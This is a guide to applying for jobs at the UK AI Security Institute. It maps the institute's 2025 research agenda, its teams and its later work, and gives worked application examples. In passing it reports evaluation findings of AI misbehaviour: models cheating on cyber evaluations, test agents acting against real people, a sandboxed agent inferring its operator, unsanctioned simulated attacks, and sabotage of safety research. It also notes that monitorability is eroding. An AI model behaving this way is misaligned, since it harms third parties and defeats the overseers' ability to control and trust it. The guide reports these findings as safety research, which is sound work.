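# How to Tailor an Application to the UK AI Security Institute's Research Agenda

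## What the institute does and what its agenda is for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced AI systems and develops ways to reduce the risks they pose. Its researchers examine the most capable models, often before release, and share their findings with ministers, allied governments and the companies that build the models. An applicant will want to read AISI's *Our Research Agenda* first. It was published on 6 May 2025 and covers the problems AISI was working on, its methods and what it hoped to do next. It is a good guide to what AISI wants, but it is easy to misuse, partly because of its age and partly because AISI wrote it for several audiences.

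The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Rishi Sunak's government launched it in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the institute's *Careers* page, the reasoning was that responsible action on AI needs technical expertise inside government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, so older papers and posts use that name.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself on its home page as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but that may change. The government's web page for a ministerial speech of 12 October 2026 carries the name of a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, though AISI's site still gave DSIT at the end of November. Anyone who mentions the department in a covering statement should copy the name from the advert.

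The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large and well funded for a government research team. Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its leadership changed during 2026, and some of its pages are out of date. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are now the directors, and wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role. In June the About page still listed Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. The careers page now calls Irving a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal a former research director. Applicants who say they look forward to working under Irving or Gal would show that they had not checked who leads the institute now.

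### A snapshot with parts missing

AISI calls the agenda "a snapshot in time" of its priorities. It covers the areas AISI focuses on, the areas it is hiring for, and directions in which it would like to collaborate. AISI intended it partly for job applicants, but also wanted to draw other research bodies to the same problems and encourage funders to pay for work on them. So a topic's inclusion does not mean AISI is hiring for it, and for some topics AISI may be hoping that others will do the work.

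A topic's absence from the agenda tells an applicant even less. AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. One of its six risk areas, dual-use science (AI that helps with legitimate research and could also help someone misuse it), gets only a single line and a footnote saying that the details are left out. A biologist could read the whole agenda and wrongly conclude that AISI has little use for biologists. AISI also describes its lists of future objectives as samples.

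The snapshot is also nineteen months old now, and some of AISI's current work arose well after it. In October 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence authority, were looking at how the state should respond to major incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

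### How AISI chooses problems, and what it does with the answers

The reasoning behind the choice of topics is probably the least outdated part of the agenda. The AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and solutions that a research organisation with government backing is best placed to deliver. AISI lists these among several considerations, so a problem need not score highly on all three.

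They still work well as a filter on one's own ideas. Chatbots that give customers wrong information about refunds are a real reliability problem, but the harm is modest, much weaker systems cause it too, and the firms losing customers have every reason to fix it themselves. By contrast, a model's growing ability to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a water network could cause severe harm, and that harm rises with each generation of models. Judging how much it matters also takes knowledge of real attackers, which the NCSC has and most university groups do not. The third factor is the easiest to skip, because plenty of important safety problems pass the first two but could be studied just as well at a company or a university.

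The agenda also lists three ways research is supposed to have an effect, and by late 2026 there were active examples of each.

AISI calls the first "state awareness", which means telling decision-makers what the research has found. In their November letter, the directors warned Andy Burnham, the prime minister, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They added, while stressing their uncertainty, that capabilities could outrun "the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read those passages to a committee of MPs the next day, and one of its members published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). At the same session, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He credited conversations with the labs as well as AISI, so the letter was only one influence, but few research groups have a prime minister among their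 readers.

A second route is through international protocols. AISI distils its findings into standards and best practices, then tries to get developers and other governments to adopt them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards during Britain's G20 presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

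The last is to act as an independent technical partner to AI companies by testing their models, telling them about dangerous capabilities and weak protections, and suggesting fixes. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) informed Parliament of the government's plans in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* and said that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

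Five terms come up constantly in this work, and adverts tend to use them without explanation. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In one AISI evaluation, researchers assembled requests for help with crime, reworded them to make a large set, ran the set on a variety of models and had a language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Elicitation is drawing out a model's best performance so that a test does not understate what it can do. AISI found that quick automated cyber tests often do understate this, so it also has specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other tools such as internet search. A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop people from misusing or attacking an AI system, such as training a model to refuse the crime requests above. A safety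 case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting.

With those in hand, compare two statements of interest, both invented:

> I have followed AI safety for several years and believe it is among the most important problems today. I want to use my machine learning background to help ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone.

> Most cyber evaluations measure what a model can do when an expert uses it. I want to measure how much a model helps people with little training, by giving two groups the same tasks, one with a frontier model and the other with only internet search. If the first group gets much further, the NCSC should plan for more attackers as well as faster ones, and developers will know which kinds of help to block before release.

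The first statement could be sent unchanged to any AI company or charity, though nothing in it is wrong and its writer may be the stronger researcher. The second starts from a severe risk that grows with model capability, proposes a measurement, and names two parties who would act differently depending on the result. It also relies on things a government institute has, such as early access to models and colleagues who know how real attacks unfold. This fits AISI's careers page, which describes the pragmatists who do well there: "You track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't."

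The second statement also has a weakness. The agenda already lists almost exactly this study among its future objectives, so proposing it proves only that the applicant has read the agenda. The applicant would still have to show that AISI has not already done the study, and what they in particular would bring to it.

### The case against working there, and the case staff make for it

AISI cannot make anyone hand over a model. Companies share unreleased models out of goodwill, and changing that would take legislation. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) think the institute has been highly effective but see its reliance on goodwill as a threat to how it operates. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Neither AISI nor British ministers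 have any authority over the US government. Access returned after 17 days, but even in a gap that short, a model can be released without AISI's tests.

The October plans did not change this. In the written statement to Parliament, Narayan said the government was working closely with the labs and Washington to "retain access", which suggests negotiation. The statement contains no new powers for AISI, but it does include a promise to consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a law on the digital defences of essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, to deal better with AI risks. One idea under consideration was a way to identify and report near misses.

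The government took a firmer step a week later, on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment to the Bill. Accounts differ on how far the amendment goes. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and punish refusal. Both could be right, since a clause with a modest stated purpose can leave ministers a lot of room when they write the detailed rules.

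Even on the broad reading, the power would belong to the government and would apply to a developer as a critical supplier, for instance because an energy company or data centre uses its model. It would not give AISI a general right to see every frontier model before release. The Bill was also not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons was considering amendments from the Lords on 24 November. Six days later, the Prime Minister's Office was still saying that the government will pass the Bill, while asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's evaluations. As of early December 2026, access remains voluntary.

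However, some people who chose to work at AISI have publicly argued for doing so. The best-known case is now dated. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving explained moving into government in April 2024 after leading safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Irving's first main reason was that safety research was advancing too slowly relative to AI itself, which made it valuable to bring risks into the open so that governments could make informed decisions and help companies coordinate on caution. The second was that technical work close to policy was even shorter of people, especially senior researchers, than safety work in the labs. Irving asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. Irving also had a personal reason, which was that safety work inside a lab also speeds up AI progress, and the arguments for accepting that trade were "uneasy to live in day to day".

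The first reason still seems to hold, judging by the directors' letter. The second needs rechecking, because AISI now has a hundred or so technical staff and Irving has left the post. An applicant who uses the scarcity argument should say which skill is scarce today.

Joseph Bloom, who leads an AISI team working on the oversight of AI systems, gave a newer argument in 2026 while recruiting for it. If governments become willing to act strongly on AI, which Bloom thinks may be the less likely case, it will matter a great deal that they already know which norms are good and how to regulate, and Britain could be influential. If they don't, Bloom argues, AISI can still make good practice easier for the labs. It can also create pressure for marginally better solutions by showing that a protection fails or that a safety argument is flawed.

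Bloom also defends the incentives of the institute's staff. They cannot hold significant conflicts of interest, and many of the senior people have little need to please a frontier lab because they could be working at one and have chosen not to. This is a fair point about individuals, though Bloom concedes that some junior staff may want lab jobs. It does less to address concerns about the institute itself, which needs the companies' goodwill whatever its employees want.

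The access problem is more serious if political will is low, which Bloom considers the more likely case. AISI's influence then comes mainly from its work with the labs, which a foreign government or a reluctant company can interrupt. If political will is high, Parliament can replace goodwill with law, though this might delay or prevent more model releases in Britain. Smith cites research finding that 7% of releases already reach Britain later than the United States or not at all, and blames regulatory friction.

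How much this should worry an applicant depends on the work they propose. Some work needs no company's permission. AISI tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, and recently found that the leading ones were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. It also maintains Inspect, its open-source software for building and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more work of this kind, including research on verifying claims about AI systems and tracing what agents do. A proposal to study unreleased models is much more at risk, and its author should be ready to explain what they would do during another 17 days without access.

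## The agenda's open problems and the teams that work on them

A proposal has to address a problem that AISI still wants solved. The agenda divides the institute's research into eleven areas. Six are kinds of risk, two are about measuring AI systems well for any kind of risk, and three are about solutions. In May 2025 these areas roughly matched AISI's teams, but several teams have since merged or changed their names.

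The objectives below come from the AI Security Institute's agenda, and the later work comes from AISI's blog. The team names come mostly from the labels on blog posts, and "unclear" means the posts don't make clear who does the work. The backgrounds are inferred from the methods AISI lists, so if a current job advert differs, the advert is more reliable.

| Area and question | Objectives in 2025 | Published since | Team now | Backgrounds that fit |
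|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber misuse:** how much does AI help people attack computer systems? | Test agents in realistic simulated networks; compare novices with and without AI | Tests of seven models on two simulated networks | Cyber & Autonomous Systems | Cyber security, building AI agents |
| **Dual-use science:** how could someone misuse AI that is good at science? | None public | Two studies of biological AI tools | Chem-Bio | Biology, chemistry, machine learning for biology |
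| **Criminal misuse:** which crimes does AI make easier than internet search does? | Measure uplift on long tasks; cover audio, images and video | A framework for three fraud and cybercrime scenarios | Unclear | Criminology, fraud investigation, evaluation design |
| **Autonomous systems:** could AI cause catastrophic harm on its own, and would it? | Measure the capabilities this would take; measure how models tend to behave | Tests of whether models would sabotage safety research | Cyber & Autonomous Systems; Red Team for behaviour | Machine learning, software engineering, risk analysis in nuclear power or aviation |
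| **Societal resilience:** what happens as society comes to depend on AI? | Track adoption; model risks such as overreliance | An analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents | Societal Resilience | Economics, sociology, data science, fieldwork |
| **Human influence:** can AI manipulate or deceive people? | Study persuasion by systems that use more than text; study long-term use of AI that seeks a relationship | A large persuasion experiment; a test of whether AI admits to being AI | Human Influence | Psychology, political science, experimental design |
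| **Science of evaluations:** how far can anyone trust the measurements? | Build statistical tools for small samples; predict a new model's capabilities | HiBayES, optstop and Transect, all tools for evaluators | Unclear | Statistics, psychometrics, machine learning |
| **Capabilities post-training:** what is the best a model can do? | Study groups of agents; find the ceiling of open-weight models | A protocol for elicitation experiments | Unclear | Machine learning engineering, reinforcement learning |
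| **Safeguard analysis:** do protections against misuse hold up? | Better tests and better protections | An example safety case | Red Team | Security of machine learning systems |
| **Control:** can people prevent harm from an AI system whose goals are wrong? | More realistic tests of oversight | ControlArena, a software library | Red Team, at least in part | Security, software engineering, machine learning |
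| **Alignment:** how can developers build AI that does not try to cause harm? | Safety cases for honesty; experiments to check the theory | A list of open problems | Unclear | Theoretical computer science, game theory, cognitive science |

### Objectives that AISI has already met in part

Some of the 2025 objectives have already led to published work, so an applicant who proposed them as new would look uninformed. Cyber misuse is probably the clearest example. When AISI wrote the agenda, it had more than 80 automated cyber tests, the hardest requiring roughly expert-level skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that models began that year to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require ten or more years of experience. Once models can do the hardest tasks, the tests can show little about how much more the models could do.

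For this, AISI planned to build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole sequence of steps. The agenda proposed ranges resembling company networks and the systems that run industrial equipment. In early 2026, AISI reported results for seven models on two ranges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then improved significantly on multi-step attacks, and by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish.

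A current proposal on cyber ranges would start from what to measure once models can finish a range, and how to do it safely. Proposing that AISI build ranges would have been current in 2025. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and it could resume most evaluation work.

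A milder warning had come in April, when AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agenda barely addresses how to make a test realistic without making it dangerous, and AISI now needs people who can solve that problem.

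The Human Influence team has also made progress on persuasion by chatbots. In December 2025, it published a study in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. A model's training and instructions affected its persuasiveness more than its size or its tailoring of arguments to the individual did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

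Repeating that experiment with a newer chatbot would be a modest contribution. But the agenda's objective was about systems that use more than text, and AISI has only started work on those. In February 2026 AISI announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, a voice AI company. In June AISI released RealityTest, which tests whether an AI system discloses what it is when asked, in text and speech and in five languages. It still seems to be an open question whether AI is more persuasive by voice than by text, though someone at AISI may already be working on it.

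AISI met another objective, a statistical package for evaluations with little data, within weeks. HiBayES came out in the same month as the agenda. The name refers to hierarchical Bayesian modelling, which helps when a test is too expensive to run many times. Suppose a model attempts four kinds of task ten times each. It succeeds twice on each of the first three kinds and six times on the fourth. Is it really better at the fourth, or was it lucky? Analysing each kind separately throws away what the other results suggest about the model, while lumping all forty attempts together hides any real difference. A simple hierarchical model does something in between:

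$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \mu + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $p_j$ is the true success rate on task type $j$, $\mu$ is the model's general level, $u_j$ is how far that task type departs from it, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of these departures. Fitting these together pulls the estimate for the fourth task type down from 60% towards the overall rate of 30%, and the pull is stronger when there are fewer attempts.

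AISI has since released optstop, which keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. But some of its other findings raise a bigger problem for the measurements. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that raising an agent's compute limit changes both its measured capability and how fast frontier AI appears to be advancing. A statistician might now do more good by investigating what a score measures than by narrowing its error bars.

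Work on crime has moved more slowly, at least in public. In the agenda, AISI acknowledged that its criminal misuse tests used only single text requests and measured only whether the model complied. The 2026 framework measures how much models assist in three complex scenarios, but it still covers only text-based models. A proposal on cloned voices in fraud would therefore address a gap that AISI named and, judging by its posts, has not filled.

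### How the teams have changed

Cyber misuse and autonomous systems are separate areas in the agenda, but one team, Cyber & Autonomous Systems, now works on both. AISI was using that name on posts by spring 2026. In 2025, the autonomy researchers were already planning to work with the cyber team on whether an AI system could attack its own developer's infrastructure.

Research on what models tend to do, as distinct from what they can do, has largely moved to the Red Team, which plays the attacker to find weaknesses. The agenda put this research under autonomous systems. In April 2026 the Red Team published work on whether models would sabotage safety research and on how their surroundings affect their behaviour. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. An applicant who wants to study misbehaviour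 may well be wrong to choose the team with "autonomous" in its name.

The Red Team has three sub-teams. Its posts cover safeguards against misuse, alignment, and the monitoring that AI companies use internally, and the sub-teams probably divide the same way. AISI credits the monitoring work to a "Control Red Team". A December 2025 post still used "Control" as a separate label, so applicants may want to check the advert before asking to join a Control team.

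The agenda does not name the Model Transparency team, which studies monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Companies commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both, which only works while those records are informative. In May 2026, AISI warned that the foundations of such oversight were likely to erode. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models AISI tests before release, some faster than they had expected.

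The agenda already included parts of this. Under autonomous systems, AISI planned to investigate where reading a model's written reasoning stops being a reliable check. But this was one item in a long list, and nobody could have guessed from it that the topic would become a team's main subject, or that AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) would call monitorability a priority research area.

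The agenda offers biologists and chemists almost nothing, but they can look to the Chem-Bio team, which both recruits and publishes. On 26 October 2026, AISI posted two of its studies. One tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models makes them safer. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training might undo it. The other tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool protects less than it seems to. This work requires people who understand both biology and machine learning.

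AISI also has an Engineering team, which does not correspond to any of the eleven areas. It works on the platform that the other teams use to run their evaluations. In June 2026 it released parts of that platform with a guide, the Engineering Playbook, written for anyone building evaluations, including individual researchers running their first one.

### Turning alignment into problems for specialists

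On paper, alignment is the area most open to people who have never worked on AI safety. The day after the agenda came out, AISI explained how its Alignment Team planned to involve them. The team takes a promising method for making AI safe and sketches the safety case a developer would need to rely on it. Some claims in that argument will have too little evidence, so the team tries to state each gap as a self-contained problem in an existing field, then find and fund researchers in that field who can solve it.

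It began with debate, a method in which AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who wins. The aim is a game that honest, accurate answers win. To rely on it, a developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when they do.
- The systems behave similarly once in use.
- Being right most of the time is safe enough.

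Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a reason to doubt the claim about rewarding correct answers. A dishonest debater can produce an argument with many steps and hide a flaw in one of them. Producing it takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows like $n^2$ or $n^3$ with the size $n$ of the problem. Refuting it can take the honest debater exponential time, which grows like $2^n$. For $n = 100$, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show where the argument fails, so training could reward the dishonest debater.

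Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025 the team was developing a new form of debate to get around it, but the proof that it works assumed that one of the players could estimate probabilities accurately. It was an open question whether a weaker assumption would be enough, and a complexity theorist can work on that without knowing much about language models or having an opinion on whether AI is dangerous. AISI thought there were enough problems like this to occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

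Even if that problem were solved, researchers would still have to show that being right most of the time is safe enough. Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small error rate. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and a system gives a million answers, about a thousand will be wrong. Most of those errors might do little damage if they were random, but a capable model with bad aims could make them on the occasions that matter most.

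Debate itself may also lead nowhere. One reader who replied to the post expected this, but still thought the exercise had turned up problems worth solving for other reasons. This is a strength of the approach for applicants, whose work could still be useful if debate fails.

Who does this work at AISI now is less clear. Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 paper that proposed debate, is no longer chief scientist. AISI's 2026 posts on alignment mainly cover the Red Team's tests of new models and the Alignment Project's grants to outside researchers. The grants fit the original plan, which always depended on outsiders, but they do not show whether AISI still employs theorists to write the safety cases and identify the problems. Anyone who wants that job should find a current advert, or ask, before building an application around debate.

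### A newer guide to AISI's priorities

On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). This was part of its response to the prime minister's promise to the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems. The paper sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent. AISI is not trying to impose them on companies, and hopes that practices developed with industry could later inform formal standards.

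The October 2026 statement differs most clearly from the 2025 agenda on when AISI expects risks to arise. Much of the agenda is about testing models shortly before or after release, often to see what people could do with them. In the statement, AISI says that risks are now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their systems, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. AISI had partly anticipated this in 2025, when its Control team was already concentrating on AI systems at work inside the companies that build them, but in October 2026 it raised the concern on behalf of the whole institute.

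The statement also calls for a different kind of result, because it is about what developers should do, while most of the agenda's objectives are things to find out. A study of how often agents exceed their instructions would suit the agenda as it stands. To suit the statement as well, the applicant should explain what a company could change during development if agents often did this, and how anyone could check that the change had worked.

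### Checking that a problem is still live

An applicant can check most ideas in an afternoon:

1. **Find the problem in the agenda.** Note the exact objective and any limits AISI admits in its existing work. If the problem is missing, carry on anyway, because AISI left things out and has taken up new subjects since.
2. **Read the relevant team's latest posts and papers.** Start with the newest and work back to May 2025. Look for studies that already answer the question and for results that change it. The October statement belongs in this step too.
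3. **Read the current advert.** It shows which team is hiring and for what. If it conflicts with the agenda, follow the advert.

The earlier idea of measuring how much a frontier model helps novices with cyber tasks still seems open, since no post on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announces a finished study, though there could be unpublished work. But the newer posts show that at least two models can complete a simulated attack on their own, so the skill of a novice using one may hardly matter. It would be better to measure how much human help a model still needs to finish an attack, and whether a novice could provide it. The advert would then help the applicant decide whether to lead with experience of running studies on people or of building agents.

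## Matching your evidence to a team and an advert

A current research problem gives an applicant something to propose, but AISI judges applicants on the skills and experience listed in each job advert, not on their choice of problem. In one advert, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, which closed in March 2026, AISI states that it has listed every selection criterion for the interview process, in line with Civil Service Commission rules. Knowledge of the agenda is not among them. An applicant who has written a detailed threat model (an account of how a harm could come about) without reading the agenda would probably do better than one who knows the agenda thoroughly but has written nothing.

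The agenda still matters because some criteria are hard to meet without knowing what AISI is trying to find out. For instance, the risk modelling team wanted people who bring their own research ideas. AISI also uses the agenda to sort applicants. Its August 2026 *Expression of Interest*, on controlling future AI agents and investigating their misbehaviour, is for researchers who feel their ideas don't fit any workstream in the current agenda. Other applicants should be able to say which workstream their ideas fit.

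### How AISI reads an application

According to UK AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, as it stood in November 2026, AISI may use AI tools to summarise an applicant's materials and help staff prioritise applications against the published criteria. AISI does not use the tools to look for information about applicants elsewhere, including online, and people make every decision. The practice is probably recent, because neither AISI's adverts from June and August nor UK AISI's *AISI Research Unit Application Privacy Notice* (2024) mentions it.

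If a CV gives only a project's title and a link, a summary of that CV may contain only the title, so it's better to state the result in the CV itself and include the link as proof. Using wording close to that of the criteria also helps a hurried reader see which evidence answers which criterion.

Applicants may use AI within limits. AISI requires every example to be true and to come from the applicant's own experience. It may withdraw an application that presents other people's ideas or experiences, or AI-generated ones, as the applicant's own. The Civil Service's *A candidate’s guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment* sets out the general rules. Applicants may use AI to research public information about the employer, identify the skills an advert asks for, organise their own examples, check their spelling and practise with mock interview questions. They must not use it to exaggerate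 or invent experience, produce generic answers to paste in, complete personality or ability tests, or answer questions during an interview. They must also not enter sensitive information about a current employer.

This rule is in some tension with AISI's interest in people who are good at directing AI agents. Applicants may have agents do much of the work in a project, and should state on the CV how much the agents did. They must claim only what they did and learned themselves. The rule covers ideas as well as experiences, so someone whose research question came from a chatbot should say so.

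### What AISI asks for

UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert for the Model Transparency team, which closed on 7 June 2026, is a good guide to what one technical team wants. For both roles, AISI required people who take ownership, finish things, and can direct AI agents while checking the quality of their work. It also wanted a record of good, relevant work, such as papers, blog posts or other public contributions. Research scientists needed to write concise proposals and "poke holes in safety claims". Research engineers needed production-quality Python and experience building systems for machine learning research.

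Across the institute, AISI also wants people who notice what needs doing and take responsibility for it, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. A pragmatist's willingness to drop work is hard to show on a CV, where people list what they finished, but one line can show it, such as "Stopped a planned six-week benchmark after a three-day pilot in which every model scored above 95%."

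*Joseph Bloom's Shortform* gives Bloom's personal view of how the Model Transparency team works. The team records what it believes before it sees the results, keeps observations apart from conclusions, and asks people inside and outside AISI to challenge its claims. An applicant can copy most of this in a small project by writing down a prediction before running anything, putting results and interpretation under different headings, and asking somebody to look for mistakes.

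Other teams want different evidence. UK AISI's *Research Assistant* advert for Human Influence required experience of planning and running experiments on people, and strong knowledge of methods such as multilevel regression. The *Research Engineer* post in Societal Impacts required maintainable Python code and experience in data engineering, machine learning engineering or web development. A well-run survey experiment would be central evidence for Human Influence and helpful for Societal Impacts, but would add little to an application to Model Transparency.

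### From criteria to a piece of work

An applicant should choose one team, then one of its current objectives. They should then list the advert's essential criteria, with a piece of finished work beside each, and choose a small public project to address the largest gap. They should leave the CV and the short written statement, which AISI asks for in technical applications, until last. People who start with the statement tend to fill it with their motivation because they have nothing else to put in it yet.

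Take an invented statistician who has spent three years on clinical trials and wants to be a research scientist in Model Transparency:

| Essential criterion | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Good, relevant work that others can see | Two papers on trial design | Anything about AI |
| Hands-on research with language models | None | Everything |
| Code for machine learning experiments | Analysis code in Python | PyTorch or Inspect |
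| Concise research proposals | A funded two-page trial proposal | Nothing |
| Finding flaws in arguments | A published letter correcting another group's analysis | A safety claim as the target |
| Directing AI agents and checking their work | Daily use of coding agents | Any record of the checks |

One project could fill most of these gaps if it runs language models in Inspect, tests an existing claim, and includes a log of the errors the statistician found in the agents' code. The log matters because an agent can write much of a small evaluation, which makes the code alone weak evidence about the person who submits it.

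### A technical example

Everything in this example is invented except the tools and papers. The statistician starts from the AI Security Institute's objective of quantifying uncertainty when an evaluation produces little data. HiBayES and optstop already cover parts of this, so the statistician looks for parts they don't cover. According to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping*, stopping early with optstop saved 57% to 97% of planned runs in tests without affecting the score estimates. But people often run an evaluation to learn which of two models is better, and two scores can be fairly precise without showing that.

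Suppose Models A and B attempt the same 40 tasks. A solves 24 and B solves 28, which is 60% against 70%. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), it is industry practice to put the best score in bold, but not necessarily to test whether the lead is statistically significant. If the statistician treats the two sets of results as independent samples, the 95% interval for B's lead is:

$$0.70-0.60 \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{40}+\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{40}} \;\approx\; 0.10 \pm 0.21$$

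B's true lead could be anywhere from about −11 to +31 points. Zero is well inside that range, so the test has not established which model is better. At the same success rates, each model would have to attempt about 173 tasks before the interval excluded zero.

Treating the samples as independent wastes information, because both models attempted the same tasks. If they agree on 34 tasks, B alone solves five, and A alone solves one, comparing the results task by task gives a standard error of $\sqrt{(6/40-0.10^2)/40}\approx 0.059$. The interval narrows to about −2 to +22 points, which still includes zero and so does not settle the ranking.

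If instead B solved everything A did and four tasks more, the same method would give an interval of about +1 to +19 points, and B would appear to be better. But the models differ on only four tasks. If neither were better, each of those tasks would be a coin flip, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. These intervals rely on an approximation that needs plenty of data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but gives inadequate estimates of uncertainty for small, specialised ones.

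One person could turn this into a project over a few weekends. The statistician writes down which of two open-weight models they expect to lead, then runs both several times on a public set of tasks in Inspect. They keep every result and replay them to see when different stopping rules would have ended the comparison, and how often each rule would have picked the wrong model. Checking after every task and stopping the first time the interval excludes zero should do badly, because each check is another opportunity to pick a winner by chance. If another rule does well, the statistician can run it live using the feature documented in UK AISI's *Early Stopping*, which lets Inspect users skip tasks or repeats based on the results so far. The optstop paper is essential reading before starting, because AISI may have already done this.

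The CV line could be:

> I built an Inspect evaluation of two open-weight models and showed that a 10-point lead on 40 tasks could be noise (95% interval −11 to +31). I published the code, the results and a log of errors I found in agent-written code.

And the statement, in three sentences:

> AISI has to compare models on tests that are too expensive to run hundreds of times. In a public project, I found that a 10-point lead on 40 tasks could be due to chance. Comparing the models task by task narrowed the interval from 42 points to 23 but still didn't show which model was better. AISI's optstop determines when one model's score is precise enough. I want to build the equivalent for comparisons, so that nobody tells a minister one model is more dangerous when the results don't distinguish them.

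This would suit a team that works on evaluation methods. For Model Transparency, the last sentence should change. One project in that team's advert was a benchmark for comparing how well people can monitor different models by reading the models' written reasoning. The statistician could offer to work out how small a difference between two models such a benchmark can detect.

### A policy example

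Someone with a policy background may not need to use Inspect. For the risk modelling team, UK AISI wanted experience of threat models or similar structured analysis, and writing that makes complex technical arguments clear to people without technical training. The work involves specifying the causes and key assumptions of a scenario, then finding mitigations that the government is well placed to carry out. A two-page brief can show all of this. It could cover harm to people's health from unreliable AI outputs, which is one of the societal risks in the agenda that AISI planned to model.

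In this invented case, a hospital wants an AI agent to read GPs' referral letters and book appointments. The brief describes one failure, in which the agent misses a warning sign of cancer in the last line of a letter and books a routine appointment. A clerk checks the booking against the agent's own summary of the letter, which leaves out the same line, so the clerk doesn't catch the mistake and the patient waits five months.

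The brief then puts numbers on the chain and labels them as assumptions. If 500 urgent letters arrive each month and the agent misses 2% of them, ten patients a month join the wrong queue. Spot checks of routine bookings, the obvious safeguard, would catch few of them. If doctors checked 5% of about 9,500 routine bookings a month, they would read some 475 letters a month and find one misplaced patient every two months. Testing the agent on the previous year's 6,000 urgent letters would be far more informative, because the same error rate would produce about 120 misses before any patient came to harm. So the brief recommends that the hospital's head of procurement not sign the contract until the supplier has run that test.

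A generic paragraph about this work in an application might read:

> I have strong analytical and communication skills and a deep interest in AI risk. I have written about the dangers of unreliable AI agents in public services, and would approach threat modelling rigorously.

A tailored version:

> I published a two-page brief on an AI agent that books hospital appointments. In it, I trace how one missed line in a GP's letter leads to a five-month wait. I estimate that spot checks would find only one such patient every two months, so I recommend that the hospital test the agent on last year's urgent letters before buying it. A retired hospital manager corrected my account of who checks the bookings, so I published a new version and kept the first online beside it.

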